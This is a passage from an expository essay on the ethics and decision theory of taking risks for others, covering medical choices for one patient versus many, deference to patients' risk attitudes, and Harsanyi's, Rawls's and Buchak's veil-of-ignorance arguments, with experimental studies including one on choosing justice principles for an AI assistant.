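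Minimising total risk leads to the same choices whether we consider one journey or all of them, provided the journeys don't affect one another. How much weight to give equality depends more on the viewpoint. Suppose one path exposes two road users to injury risks of 3 and 1 in a million, and another exposes each of them to 2.5 in a million. The first path has a total of 4 and a difference of 2, while the second has a total of 5 and no difference. A planner that minimises the total plus a weight times the difference will choose the equal path whenever the weight is above 0.5.

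If the two people regularly swap places, this choice makes both worse off, because each would face an average risk of 2.5 in a million per encounter on the equal path, compared with 2 on the unequal one. But if one is always the cyclist and the other is always in a car, the unequal path puts the cyclist at the higher risk every time, and she has good reason to prefer the equal one. A planner that predicts only the next few seconds can't distinguish these cases. To choose the weight, the engineers would need to know how risks add up for the same people over months of traffic.

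## A treatment for one patient, for another person and for a group

Doctors treat patients one at a time, but the guidelines they consult usually rest on trials and cost analyses of groups of patients. In 1990, the physician Donald Redelmeier and the psychologist Amos Tversky tested whether this difference affects medical decisions. They described either one patient or a group of similar patients and asked participants what they would do. Tversky (1992), in *Decision Under Conflict*, reports that physicians who considered one patient were more likely to order an additional test, spend more time on the assessment, and recommend a therapy that would probably succeed but might do harm.

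The findings about tests and time may show only that doctors make more effort when they picture an individual. The finding about the therapy concerns risk. Redelmeier and Tversky's respondents found the therapy more attractive for one patient than for a group, which is surprising. The therapy did more good than harm on average, so a cautious person who cares about the total benefit should find it more attractive for a group, just as Samuelson's colleague preferred a hundred bets to one.

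Tversky attributes all these results to physicians. But researchers who later studied the same scenario say that students judged the risky therapy, and that they read about a woman with a blood condition. This makes the result weaker evidence about how doctors decide.

### Are many patients like many bets?

Michael DeKay and colleagues repeated the scenario in 2000 with members of the public. They did not find the difference, although their sample was large enough to detect it. Whether people considered one patient or many accounted for about 4% of the variation in answers in the original experiment, but only about a third of 1% in the repetition. When DeKay and colleagues improved the wording of the possible answers, participants were slightly more willing to recommend the therapy for the group. In a 1994 study of physicians, Hux, Levinton and Naylor found no evidence that willingness to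 prescribe a drug to one patient differed from willingness to recommend it in a practice guideline.

Another experiment, on flu vaccines, tested two possible explanations for the conflicting results. Redelmeier and Tversky had described risks to an individual as probabilities and risks to a group as numbers of people, and people may reason differently about the two formats. Doctors may also reason differently from students. In the new experiment, 69 resident physicians and medical students and 99 undergraduates ranked nine vaccines and the option of no vaccine, either for one patient or for 1,000. Some saw the risks as percentages and others saw them as numbers of people. Without a vaccine, 60% of people would catch the flu. The vaccines reduced that risk but sometimes caused a reaction twice as bad as flu, and all nine were better on average than no vaccine.

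The table shows the average rank that participants gave to no vaccine, where 10 is the worst.

| | Percentages | Numbers of people |
|---|---|---|
| One patient | 8.40 | 8.39 |
| 1,000 patients | 7.54 | 8.79 |

If people thought about 1,000 patients as Samuelson's colleague thought about a hundred bets, they would rank the option of no vaccine closer to 10 for the group than for one patient. The average ranking moved that way when the question used numbers of people and the other way when it used percentages, but neither change was statistically significant. Doctors and undergraduates gave similar answers. Undergraduates who had ranked the vaccines for one patient tended to predict, wrongly, that vaccination would look better to them if they were choosing for 1,000.

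These experiments weaken the suggestion that doctors depart from guidelines because they think differently about risk when they are treating one patient. They also do not support the idea that people become more risk neutral when they consider many patients, as they often do when they consider many bets.

One likely reason is that money adds up in a way that health does not. Someone who wins five bets of $200 and loses five of $100 has $500 more than before. If five patients each gain 10 years of life and five others each lose 2, the total rises by 40 years, but the patients who lost years are no better off. In 2005, DeKay and Kim found that people thought it less appropriate to add up results across patients than across one person's bets. Repeating a gamble also increased its appeal less when people thought the results could not be pooled. This happened outside medicine too, for example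 when air miles went into separate accounts or meal tickets were valid only on particular days.

Redelmeier and Tversky's later work fits this explanation. In 1992, they found that physicians and students were more willing to recommend a risky treatment for one patient's chronic knee pain when they considered repeated treatments, whose good and bad results would all go to the same person.

### Caution about each patient or about the total

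If people do refuse to add up results across patients, they may be making a mistake. Stefánsson, in *Longtermism and social risk-taking*, imagines a physician considering an intervention with an even chance of lowering a patient's wellbeing by 1 unit or raising it by 2. He thinks the physician might reasonably refuse it for one patient. But he argues that even a moderately cautious decision-maker should choose it for 100 patients if their results were independent, because total wellbeing would almost certainly rise.

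This is Samuelson's bet with units of wellbeing in place of hundreds of dollars. Stefánsson considers a social planner with the risk function r(p) = p², and another who is risk neutral but gives any fall in total wellbeing three times the weight of an equal rise. Both refuse the intervention for one patient and accept it for three. The last column of the table adds a planner who uses r(p) = p² to score each patient's gamble separately and sums the scores. Not intervening scores 0 in every case.

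| Number of patients | Cautious about the total | Counts falls in the total three times | Cautious about each patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.25 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| 2 | −0.13 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.75 | −0.75 |
| 100 | 41.55 | 50.00 | −25.00 |

A planner who is cautious about each patient separately never accepts, because each patient lowers the score by 0.25. She decides the same way for one patient as for a hundred, as most participants in the vaccine experiment seem to have done. So taking the impersonal view makes a cautious person nearly risk neutral only if she adds up the results before applying her caution.

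The difference disappears if the interventions all succeed or fail together. A planner who is cautious about the total then scores three interventions at −0.75, exactly as she would if she considered each patient separately. The planner who counts falls three times scores them at −1.5. (Stefánsson gives −6, because he forgets to halve the loss, but she refuses either way.)

The difference is greatest when one patient benefits exactly when the other is harmed. Suppose a drug helps whichever of two patients carries a certain gene and harms the other, and the doctor can't tell who carries it. Treating both will certainly raise their total wellbeing by 1 unit, so both of Stefánsson's planners accept. But one patient will certainly be harmed, and the doctor would have to tell her that someone else's benefit had made up for it.

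Stefánsson considers the objection that only losses to particular people matter, and he rejects it because it would block redistribution. If a planner counted every person's loss three times, she would refuse to take 1 unit from someone well off to give 2 to someone badly off, since −3 + 2 is negative. This reply works against a planner who gives extra weight to each person's losses, but not against one who is cautious only about each person's risks. If the transfer's outcome is certain, it involves no risk, and the second planner would score it at −1 + 2 = 1.

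Her difficulty is that she must turn down a programme that is almost certain to do more good than harm and that has an expected benefit for every patient. She can reply that it would leave about half of the patients worse off. This reply is weaker if the same patients will need many such interventions over the years, because each patient's gains would then probably make up for their own losses.

Stefánsson argues that the other risks society faces can make a single intervention acceptable to a planner, just as the colleague's savings in shares could make a single bet acceptable. He supposes that she expects total wellbeing of 100 over some period, but thinks it could be as low as −5 or as high as 205. With r(p) = p², this future scores 62.03 without the intervention and 62.27 with it. If she were certain that the total would otherwise be 100, the intervention would lower the score to 99.75.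 Unlike Samuelson's colleague, the planner doesn't have to commit herself to accepting later gambles, because these other risks exist whatever she decides. But this argument too works only for someone who is cautious about the total, because uncertainty about other people's futures doesn't make the intervention any safer for the patient who receives it.

If each of the 100 patients also has r(p) = p², each would refuse the intervention for herself. A planner who accepts it for all of them would then impose on each a gamble that she would have turned down. Whether that is wrong depends partly on how someone choosing for one other person should treat that person's attitude to risk.

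### Three answers for one other person

In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, Thoma separates this question from the difficulties of groups. She considers one decision-maker and one patient who can differ only in their attitudes to risk, and assumes that the decision-maker knows the patient's. If reason allows more than one such attitude, there are three main views about which one she should use:

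- *Permissive*: she may use any reasonable attitude, including her own.
- *Required*: she must use one particular attitude, such as risk neutrality or strong caution, whatever she or the patient prefers.
- *Deferential*: she must use the patient's attitude, or her best guess at it after taking reasonable steps to find out.

Suppose a risk-neutral doctor is choosing between two treatments for a cautious patient. One means a certain loss of 2 years, and the other a 10% chance of losing 18. On the permissive view, she may choose either treatment. On the deferential view, she must choose the certain loss. If the required attitude is risk neutrality, she must choose the gamble.

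Public bodies already choose whether to defer to patients' attitudes to risk, often without discussing it. An agency that ranks treatments by their expected quality-adjusted life-years applies risk neutrality to everyone, even if most patients are cautious. An agency comes closer to deferring to patients if it asks people which gambles they would accept and ranks treatments accordingly. Thoma suggests that the duty to defer may be stronger for a relative or doctor who takes the patient's place than for an official making a decision that was never the patient's to make.

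Buchak finds it intuitive that we must defer to a person's attitude to risk when we know it. She supports this by arguing that the attitude helps determine which gambles are in that person's interest. On this view, the certain loss would be better for a cautious patient and the gamble better for a risk-neutral one. Others appeal to autonomy: Jonker argues that respecting a patient means choosing as she would have chosen, and Hecht argues that overriding her attitude would be objectionably paternalistic.

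Luc Bovens has the opposite intuition. He thinks a decision-maker may reasonably choose more cautiously for other people than those people would choose for themselves, even if their own choices would be rational and fully informed. She feels responsible for what she does to others, and may say she can't risk a terrible result while she is in charge.

Thoma raises two problems for this defence. If the doctor's distress matters because it is unpleasant, it should count as one of the outcomes, and then she is no longer choosing purely for the patient. Bovens must therefore mean that the distress is a sign that the doctor may choose the attitude to risk. But if she may choose it, he needs another reason why she may be more cautious than the patient but not more daring. A doctor could equally say that she can't let a patient miss the only chance of a cure on her watch.

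### When nobody knows the patient's attitude

An unconscious stranger can't tell the doctor how she feels about risk. For such cases, Buchak proposes using the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. She counts fewer attitudes as reasonable than as rational, because she thinks some extreme attitudes are rational but too unusual to impose on someone else. Suppose the reasonable attitudes range from risk neutrality to r(p) = p². Under Buchak's principle, the doctor must then choose as if every unknown patient had r(p) = p², so the doctor accepts the certain loss of 2 years.

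Buchak's reason is that no reasonable patient could fault the doctor for being too cautious within this range, but a patient could fault her for taking a risk that the most cautious reasonable person would refuse. Thoma objects that Buchak does not explain this asymmetry. A risk-neutral patient who loses 2 years for certain does seem to have a complaint, since she would have preferred a 90% chance of losing none.

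The rule is also hard to reconcile with the deferential view when the doctor has some evidence about the patient's attitude to risk. Suppose surveys showed that 95 out of 100 similar patients would take the gamble. The doctor's best guess would be that this patient would take it too. If the rule still counts her attitude as unknown, the doctor must ignore the surveys and choose as if she were one of the five who would decline.

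Buchak later offered a different justification, in which a risky choice distributes benefits among the people the patient might become. She loses 18 years in one possible future and none in the others. A doctor who gives priority to the worst-off of these possible selves will choose cautiously. Thoma points out that this argument, if it works, seems to apply just as well when the doctor knows that the patient is daring. Buchak would need to explain why the patient's own attitude then overrides the claims of her worst-off possible self.

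Hecht argues that a decision-maker may even take a gamble with a lower expected value than the safe option if the gamble might lift someone above the threshold of a minimally decent life, to which everyone is entitled. Suppose the threshold is 10 units of wellbeing and a patient will have 4 without treatment. A safe treatment would raise her to 6. A risky one has a 20% chance of raising her to 12 and otherwise does nothing. Its expected result is lower, at 5.6, but it offers her only chance of a minimally decent life.

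Jonker draws the opposite conclusion from the vulnerability of people in this position, such as those whom development policy is meant to help. She thinks their vulnerability gives decision-makers especially strong reasons to be cautious when they don't know people's attitudes. Her argument is more persuasive if a failed gamble would push the patient below 4, where she might not survive another setback, than if it would leave her where she started.

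### Something the patient values, or a way of getting it

Since people's intuitions conflict, Thoma looks for a deeper reason to defer. She asks why a doctor should follow a patient's wishes when there is no risk, and then whether that reason extends to attitudes to risk. The answer depends on what an attitude to risk is. A cautious patient may dislike a 10% chance of disaster in itself, as well as the disaster. Or she may care only about how long she lives, and caution may be her way of pursuing a longer life.

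Thoma's test is a case in which a doctor gives a cautious patient a gamble she would have refused, and she loses no years of life. If caution is only her way of pursuing life-years, she has everything she wanted, although the doctor pursued it differently than she would have. If she also cares about the chances themselves, the doctor has imposed a risk she disliked for its own sake, and the good outcome doesn't cancel that.

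The theories of Stefánsson and Bradley and of Weirich allow people to dislike risk itself, so the usual reasons for deferring to a patient's values easily extend to her feelings about chances. If a doctor should respect her values because they determine what is good for her, are the best evidence of what is good for her, or are hers to decide, then the doctor should respect those feelings too.

Buchak's position is awkward because she regards caution as only a way of pursuing one's ends. A doctor who wants 20 more years for the patient as much as the patient does, but pursues them in a different, reasonable way, still seems to be pursuing the patient's good. Nebel and Buchak give this some support in a later paper, where they argue that if people with reasonable attitudes to risk could rank two gambles differently, it is indeterminate which gamble is better for a person, whatever her own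 attitude. This undermines most of the argument that a cautious patient has an interest in caution.

A defender of deference could still appeal to autonomy and say that people are entitled to decide how others pursue ends on their behalf. Thoma doubts that this entitlement covers every habit. She imagines a shopper who always takes the left-hand of two equally good heads of lettuce. Someone shopping for him would not disrespect him by taking the right-hand one. If an attitude to risk is a similar habit, a doctor has no duty to follow it.

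The comparison is not quite fair to cautious patients, because the shopper's habit only breaks ties and he gives up nothing for it, whereas a cautious patient gives up expected years of life. Thoma allows that attitudes to risk may be important character traits, or may resemble resolutions about how to weigh good and bad chances. But she notes that a resolution puts pressure mainly on the person who made it. A cautious person may also be content to let someone bolder act for her, as a nervous investor may hire an adventurous fund manager.

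This last possibility is a reason to ask patients in advance how they would want others to choose for them, as well as how they would choose for themselves. If a patient says that she wants her doctor to be bolder than she is, respecting her autonomy seems to mean choosing boldly. But many people will not have thought about it, and a person's caution may be partly a dislike of risk and partly a way of pursuing other things. Thoma warns that these would be hard to tell apart in practice.

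### A patient whose attitude may change

Deference also assumes that the patient has one attitude to defer to. In *What to do when a transformative experience might change your attitudes*, Pettigrew describes a patient who arrives at hospital unconscious. The doctor thinks there is a 25% chance that she has Ailment 1 and a 75% chance that she has Ailment 2. The table shows how good each treatment would be for her in each case.

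| | Ailment 1 (25%) | Ailment 2 (75%) | Expected utility | Score with r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 10 | 7 | 7.75 | 7.19 |
| Treatment B | 2 | 10 | 8.00 | 6.50 |

A deferential doctor gives her Treatment B if her family says that she is risk neutral, and Treatment A if they say that her risk function is r(p) = p². But suppose that her risk function is now r(p) = p², and that she would become risk neutral if she received Treatment A and had Ailment 2, but would otherwise stay cautious. If she did become risk neutral, she might conclude that caution had still led to a mediocre result, and that Treatment B would have been the better choice.

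Neither treatment is then sure to leave her satisfied with the doctor's decision. If the doctor chooses Treatment B, she will certainly wake up with an attitude that favoured Treatment A. If the doctor chooses A, there is a 75% chance that she will wake up with one that favoured B.

When a treatment might change what a patient values, Pettigrew recommends averaging the patient's values from before and after the treatment, separately for each possible result. This does not work for attitudes to risk, because a risk function combines all the possible results of a treatment into one score. The doctor therefore needs a single risk function for Treatment A, but averaging would give one for Ailment 1 and another for Ailment 2, with no good reason to pick either.

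Pettigrew next tries Pietro Cibinel's idea of limiting the complaints that the patient could fairly make. She has a complaint if she would have preferred the other treatment and it would in fact have been better for her. The strength of the complaint is how much better off she would have been. Treatment A could lead to a complaint of strength 10 − 7 = 3, if she has Ailment 2, and Treatment B to one of strength 10 − 2 = 8, if she has Ailment 1.

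A doctor who minimises the worst possible complaint chooses Treatment A, but this rule is extremely cautious and ignores how likely each complaint is. If she minimises the expected complaint, she chooses Treatment B, where it is 0.25 × 8 = 2, compared with 0.75 × 3 = 2.25 for Treatment A. If she weights the complaints with r(p) = p², Treatment A is better, with a weighted complaint of about 2.8 compared with 3.5 for Treatment B. So the doctor still has to choose between the two attitudes the patient might have.

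She could also build the patient's caution into the utilities and then maximise expected utility as usual. This reproduces the patient's choices, but Pettigrew finds the resulting utilities very strange. Suppose a safe option is worth 4 or 5, with equal probability. For a person with r(p) = p², the adjusted utilities are 6 for the worse result and 2.5 for the better one. A patient who really had these utilities would hope for the worse result, so the adjusted utilities don't describe what the actual patient wants.

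A doctor could avoid all this by using the attitude the patient had on arrival, much as doctors follow written instructions a patient signed earlier. This rule is workable, and here it leads to Treatment A. But it puts the patient's earlier self ahead of her later self, who will live with the result.

### How people choose for others

In practice, people do not seem to follow any of these rules consistently. Thoma reports that a 2020 meta-analysis by Evan Polman and Kaiyang Wu found relatively little connection between people's predictions of what others would choose and the choices they made for them. This counts against the idea that people generally try to defer, since someone trying to defer would choose what she predicted the other person would choose.

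People choosing for others do not consistently follow their own attitude to risk or a single cautious standard. They take fewer risks for others than for themselves in some settings, and more in others. Polman and Wu discuss one possible explanation for the extra caution, that people feel bad about causing a bad result for someone else more strongly than they feel good about causing a good one. This resembles the doctor's worry in Bovens's argument, but it doesn't explain why people sometimes take more risks for others.

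Thoma observes that only the permissive view avoids the conclusion that people regularly fail in their duty when they take risks for others. This is weak support for the permissive view. People may neglect a duty to defer because they find it hard to set their own feelings aside, or because they have never considered that someone else's attitude to risk might matter.

A more direct experiment would tell participants which gambles another person accepts for herself and then ask them to choose for her. If their choices still differed from hers, their reasons would help show whether they had decided against deferring to her or had not thought of it. The experimenter could also tell some participants that they would never learn how the gambles turned out. If those participants took more risks, this would suggest that much of people's caution when choosing for others protects the chooser.

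## Choosing without knowing who you will be

Someone who chooses for other people may be cautious partly because she fears blame or regret. In the thought experiment called the veil of ignorance, she instead imagines that she is one of the people affected, without knowing which one, and asks what she would want for her own sake. This is still a first-person choice under risk, because she might turn out to be any of them. But she can't favour her actual position, so her answer can serve as an impersonal judgement about the whole group.

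The economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls both used this idea to judge how a society should share out advantages, but they reached different conclusions.

### From an equal chance to the average

Harsanyi's argument has three premises, as Buchak explains in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017):

1. Behind the veil, you have an equal chance of being each of the *n* people in the society.
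2. Everyone agrees, on a common scale, how good each life would be for the person living it.
3. A rational person maximises expected utility.

If *u₁* to *uₙ* are the utilities of the *n* lives, your expected utility is (1/n) × u₁ + … + (1/n) × uₙ, which is the average utility of the society. So you should prefer the policy with the highest average. If the population is fixed, that policy also has the highest total, so the argument supports utilitarianism.

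Suppose Policy X would leave 20% of people with a utility of 1, 50% with 4, 29% with 6 and 1% with 7, while Policy Y would give everyone 4. These are the numbers from the choice between a start-up and a stable job, with shares of the population in place of probabilities. Policy X has an average utility of 4.01, so Harsanyi's chooser narrowly prefers it.

The conclusion depends on what utility means. If utility only represents preferences between gambles, a chooser's caution may already be part of her utilities. Someone whose utility is the square root of wellbeing would prefer two people at 1.5 each to one at 4 and one at 0, although the unequal pair has more wellbeing in total. Harsanyi's argument leads to utilitarianism about wellbeing only if the chooser is risk neutral about wellbeing.

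### Rawls and the worst position

Rawls held that people behind the veil can't assign probabilities to ending up in any particular position. He also doubted that they could measure every life on a common scale, although they could tell which group was worst off. He therefore recommended maximin, the rule of choosing the arrangement whose worst position is best. The worst off have 1 under Policy X and 4 under Policy Y, so the rule selects Policy Y. Rawls applied maximin to goods such as income, opportunities and the bases of self-respect, and only after securing basic liberties for everyone.

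Maximin seems extremely cautious, and Thoma cites Rawls's treatment of the veil as a famous defence of a requirement to be risk averse. Rawls denied that his argument depends on an unusual dislike of risk. The people behind his veil don't know their own psychology, so they can't choose based on a personal preference for safety.

Besides the missing probabilities, Rawls appealed to what people could accept once they learned their positions. A utilitarian policy may require the worst off to live with less so that people who already have more can gain more, and Rawls thought this an extreme psychological demand. Under maximin, the better off have to give something up too, but he thought they would find this easier to accept because they would remain more fortunate.

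### A cautious chooser behind the veil

Buchak keeps Harsanyi's assumptions that the chooser has an equal chance of being each person and that everyone's utility is measured on a common scale, but she has the chooser maximise risk-weighted expected utility. Since reasonable people differ in their attitudes to risk, she must say which attitude the chooser should have. She picks the most cautious reasonable one, which she also recommends when someone chooses for a stranger. Everyone behind the veil then has the same attitude to risk and reaches the same answer.

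If that attitude is r(p) = p², Policy X scores 3.10 and the chooser prefers Policy Y. When we treat this preference as a judgement about society, the risk function weights people by their rank. The table gives Policy X's score under each of the three rules for a society divided into two groups of equal size.

| Rule | Weight on the worse-off half | Weight on the better-off half | Gain to the better-off half that makes up for a loss of 1 to the worse-off half | Policy X (Policy Y: 4) |
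|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average utility | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 4.01 |
| Rank-weighted, r(p) = p² | 0.75 | 0.25 | 3 | 3.10 |
| Maximin | 1 | 0 | no gain is enough | 1 |

Buchak calls her view relative prioritarianism. It gives more weight to the interests of the relatively worse off, but some weight to everyone's. She doesn't treat inequality as bad in itself.

She defends this use of caution partly on grounds of fairness, arguing that we should balance different people's interests as we would balance the possible futures of one stranger. She also appeals to the complaints people could make. We owe an explanation to anyone who would have done better under another policy, and the worse off that person is, the stronger the explanation must be. The better off could fairly easily accept losing 20 units so that the worse off gain 10, but they might not accept losing 2,000 for the same gain, a loss that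 maximin would require.

The weights are no better justified than the choice of risk attitude. A risk-neutral chooser would favor utilitarianism. Buchak also considers giving the chooser the attitude most typical of real people, who tend to give extra weight to small chances of very good results as well as very bad ones. Society would then have to give extra weight to the very best off as well as the worst off.

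Arguments from the veil also face the objection that they ignore the difference between one person and many. Someone who accepts a worse result in one possible future for a better result in another may benefit from the trade herself, but when a society makes such a trade, one person loses and another gains. Buchak answers that a person may take more risks in her own life than the default attitude recommends, but may not impose such trade-offs on others. Her answer fits evidence, discussed by Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve, that people trade more freely between their own possible futures than between different people.

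Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, argues that this defence fails because it depends on the untenable assumption that one has an equal chance of being anyone. Buchak adopts this assumption from Harsanyi without arguing for it at length. She treats it as a way of giving everyone's interests the same weight, not as a claim about what people behind the veil would know.

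### When the policy's results are uncertain too

Buchak considers only policies whose results are certain. Nebel (2020), in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, asks how Buchak's chooser would compare policies that might turn out in different ways. The chooser then doesn't know who she will be or what each policy will do.

Suppose the results for two people, Cat and Dan, depend on a coin toss. The chooser has an equal chance of being Cat after heads, Dan after heads, Cat after tails or Dan after tails. Nebel argues that she should treat these as four possible results of a single gamble, since she cares only about her own welfare. The table scores three of his policies with weights equivalent to r(p) = p².

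| Policy | Heads (Cat, Dan) | Tails (Cat, Dan) | Worth to Cat | Worth to Dan | Value of the distribution (heads, tails) | Worth behind the veil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 32, 32 | 56, 24 | 38 | 26 | 32, 32 | 30 |
| L | 24, 32 | 56, 32 | 32 | 32 | 26, 38 | 30 |
| M | 52, 24 | 24, 52 | 31 | 31 | 31, 31 | 31 |

Behind the veil, Buchak's chooser picks Policy M over Policies K and L. But Cat and Dan, who know who they are and have the same attitude to risk, would both prefer Policy L. And by Buchak's own weights, Policy K leads to a better distribution than Policy M whichever way the coin lands.

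These conflicts arise because an outcome's weight depends on its rank, and its rank depends on which other outcomes are on the list. Combining the two sides of the coin into one list of four outcomes changes the ranks. A risk-neutral chooser doesn't have this problem, because she gets the same number whether she averages over people or coin tosses first.

Buchak's chooser could instead deal with the coin and her uncertainty about who she will be one at a time. If she first values each possible distribution and then considers the coin, she may go against what everyone prefers. If she first values each person's gamble and then considers who she might be, she may choose a policy that leads to a worse distribution however the coin lands. Nebel sees no reason for her to prefer either order. He also shows that the same conflict affects any decision theory in which a person's preference between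 two gambles can depend on results that both gambles share.

Buchak could restrict her argument to policies with known results, but the results of few real policies are known. She could also drop the veil of ignorance and rely on people's complaints. Nebel thinks this would still not support a policy like M, because nobody can justify M to Cat or Dan when both would rather have L.

### The lane-changing car from behind the veil

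The veil gives a much clearer answer when the only possible results are life and death. In Thoma's lane-changing case, staying has a 0.3% chance of killing the pedestrian, and moving has a 0.1% chance of killing both people in the other car. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the three faces these risks of death:

- *Staying*: 1/3 × 0.3% = 0.1%
- *Moving*: 2/3 × 0.1% = about 0.067%

Attitudes to risk make no difference here. In Buchak's theory, the risk function never falls as a probability rises, so nobody may prefer a smaller chance of surviving to a larger one. Even the cautious decider with r(p) = 1 − √(1 − p), who chose to stay in the lane before, would now choose to move, because this function gives death a weight of about 0.032 if the car stays and 0.026 if it moves. Someone who considered only the worst possible result would be indifferent, since she might die either way.

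The decider stayed in the lane to rule out two deaths in a single encounter. But a risk-bearer's own chance of survival doesn't depend on whether somebody else would die with her. Behind the veil, her chance of death is the expected number of deaths divided by three, so she agrees with the designer who considers 100,000 encounters at once, and only the person deciding about a single encounter has a reason to disagree.

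The same reasoning applies to the rescue centre. Suppose you might be any of the four people the team could save. Your chance of survival is 25% if the team goes to the accident where it is certain to save one person, and 37.5% if it tries to save the other three. Even if the attempt to save three has only a 34% chance of success, your chance is 25.5%. You would want the team to attempt the risky rescue even if the choice arose only once, without thousands of repetitions to make a better total likely.

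Behind the veil, it also doesn't matter whether rescues succeed or fail independently. If a hundred rescue centres run the same software, and its success rate is equally likely to be 90% or 10%, your chance of survival is still 37.5%. A designer with r(p) = p² who cared about the total number of lives saved would refuse that gamble. The veil therefore supports ranking the options by expected lives saved, even when many copies of a system might fail together.

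Another possible objection to the veil is that someone behind it who cared only about her own survival would be indifferent between a policy certain to kill one person in ten and a policy with a 10% chance of killing everyone. Many people would find the second policy far worse, because it could destroy a whole community.

A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Rawls' veil of ignorance supports maximizing expected value*, uses a similar case, in which 500 people each have an 80% chance of survival under one option and 90% under a riskier one. It concludes that refusing the risk would be for the decider's emotional benefit. That doesn't follow if the decider is worried about the survivors. If grief or the loss of a community counts, the people behind the veil face more than two possible results, and their attitudes to risk can matter again.

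### People who know where they stand

Real people usually know whether they walk or drive. The pedestrian is in danger only if the car stays in its lane, and the people in the other car are in danger only if it leaves that lane. Each side therefore has a clear preference, which again doesn't depend on attitudes to risk.

Many people walk on some days and drive on others. If someone is the pedestrian in a fraction *q* of her risky encounters, her average risk is q × 0.3% if cars stay and (1 − q) × 0.1% if they move. Moving is safer for her if *q* is above one quarter. A professional driver who seldom walks would be safer if cars stayed, and a child who never drives would be safer if cars moved.

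A defender of the veil can tell the driver to set her position aside, since the equal chance is meant to treat everyone's interests alike. But this shows only that she would have chosen the policy if she had not known who she was, not that she has anything to gain from it.

Contractualists hold that rules must be justifiable to each person. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* describes their disagreement about how to apply this to risk. Those who take the *ex ante* view, such as Aaron James and Johann Frick, ask whether society can justify a risk to each person given her prospects beforehand, while those who take the *ex post* view ask whether it can justify what actually happens to her.

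In the lane-changing case, the pedestrian can complain beforehand that staying adds 0.3 percentage points to her risk of death. Each person in the other car can complain that moving adds 0.1 points to theirs. The pedestrian has the strongest complaint, so the *ex ante* view favours moving. After a fatal crash, if contractualists compare losses one person at a time, each death is equally serious, whether the victim was the pedestrian or someone in the other car. The *ex post* view therefore gives no verdict unless the number of deaths also counts.

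The two views conflict more sharply over risks that benefit everyone. Suppose a faster setting for self-driving cars would save each of a million people a few minutes a day and give each a one-in-a-million risk of death. Each of them might think beforehand that the risk is worth taking. But there is a 63% chance that at least one will die, and nobody's saved minutes are comparable to that person's loss. The *ex post* view seems to forbid the setting, along with much ordinary traffic. The *ex ante* view allows it, although someone will probably die for the convenience of others.

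Attitudes to risk matter to this bargain because a cautious person might refuse it and a bolder one might accept it. Tobey Scharding argues that honouring each person's attitude would be unworkable. She proposes that a public risk is justifiable if someone with the population's average attitude to risk would accept it. This would give regulators a single standard for judging the faster setting, but it would not settle the lane-changing case, where the pedestrian and the driver disagree even if they have the same attitude to risk.

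### Veil experiments with life and death

Researchers have also tested whether the veil changes what people choose. Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good*, ran seven experiments with over 6,000 participants. People in the veil group first said what they would want a decision-maker to do if they themselves could be any of the people affected, and then judged the ordinary version of the same dilemma.

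People asked to reason as if they didn't know who they would be chose the option with the better overall result more often than a control group did. This happened in a classic philosophical dilemma, a medical dilemma, a policy choice about self-driving cars and a real donation to one of two charities. Huang and colleagues report that neither anchoring on an earlier answer nor merely thinking about probabilities or other people's perspectives could explain the effect.

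*Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias* reports two later experiments on the shortage of ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic. Huang, Bernhard and colleagues asked people which policy they would prefer if they didn't know whether they were younger or older. This shifted preferences towards saving younger patients, both in a first study with 414 participants and in the team's own replication with 1,276. Older participants, who had opposed that policy, came to favour it.

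In *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, Greene, Huang and Bazerman argue that their findings support consequentialist approaches to ethics, which judge acts by their results. But dilemmas about who lives can't show whether Harsanyi or Buchak is right. Suppose either one person or five others will die. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the six has a 1/6 risk of death if the one dies and a 5/6 risk if the five die. On both theories, she should choose the smaller risk.

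### Choosing a principle for an AI assistant

The theories recommend different choices when results vary by degree and helping the worst off lowers the total. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) tested such a choice in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, which reports five online studies that recruited 2,508 people in total. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees for a bonus, in fields with either many trees or few. The participant chose a principle for an AI assistant, which would either help those with the poorest fields or collect as many trees as possible by helping those with the richest. Only some participants knew their own field when they chose.

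The table shows how the veil affected support for helping the worst off. An odds ratio of 2.6 means that the odds of choosing that principle were 2.6 times as high behind the veil.

| Study | People recruited | What the study tested | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | the basic written task | 9.3 |
| 2 | 890 | the same task with a larger sample | 2.6 |
| 3 | 891 | a game in real time | 2.2 |
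| 4 | 253 | telling people that the rest of the group were bots | 4.5 |
| 5 | 235 | calling the principles "A" and "B" | no significant effect |

The estimate from the first study is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 to 37.6, so the two large studies are a better guide to the size of the effect. The last study suggests that the wording matters, though its sample was so small that the study could have missed a modest effect.

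Weidinger and colleagues then gave participants a new field and asked them to choose again. In the second study, some people who had chosen to help the worst off now stood to gain by choosing the largest harvest instead. Among them, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 30% of the control group, who had known their position. The veil had no such effect on people who had first chosen the largest harvest and now stood to gain by switching. Of these, 29% of those who had chosen behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 33% of the control group.

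Buchak's theory could explain a preference for helping the worst off as caution about one's own bonus. Weidinger and colleagues think fairness mattered more. In their first study, mentioning fairness accounted for about 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5%. However, participants explained their choices after making them, and someone who has just helped the worst off will naturally describe this as fair. The study with bots also fits caution better than fairness, since only the participant could lose anything. But even in that study, attitudes to risk explained less of the variation than mentions of fairness did.

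An earlier experiment by Hannah Schildberg-Hörisch separated the two motives more directly. People behind the veil gave more priority to the worst off when their decision affected others than when it affected only themselves. Caution about their own result can't explain that difference.

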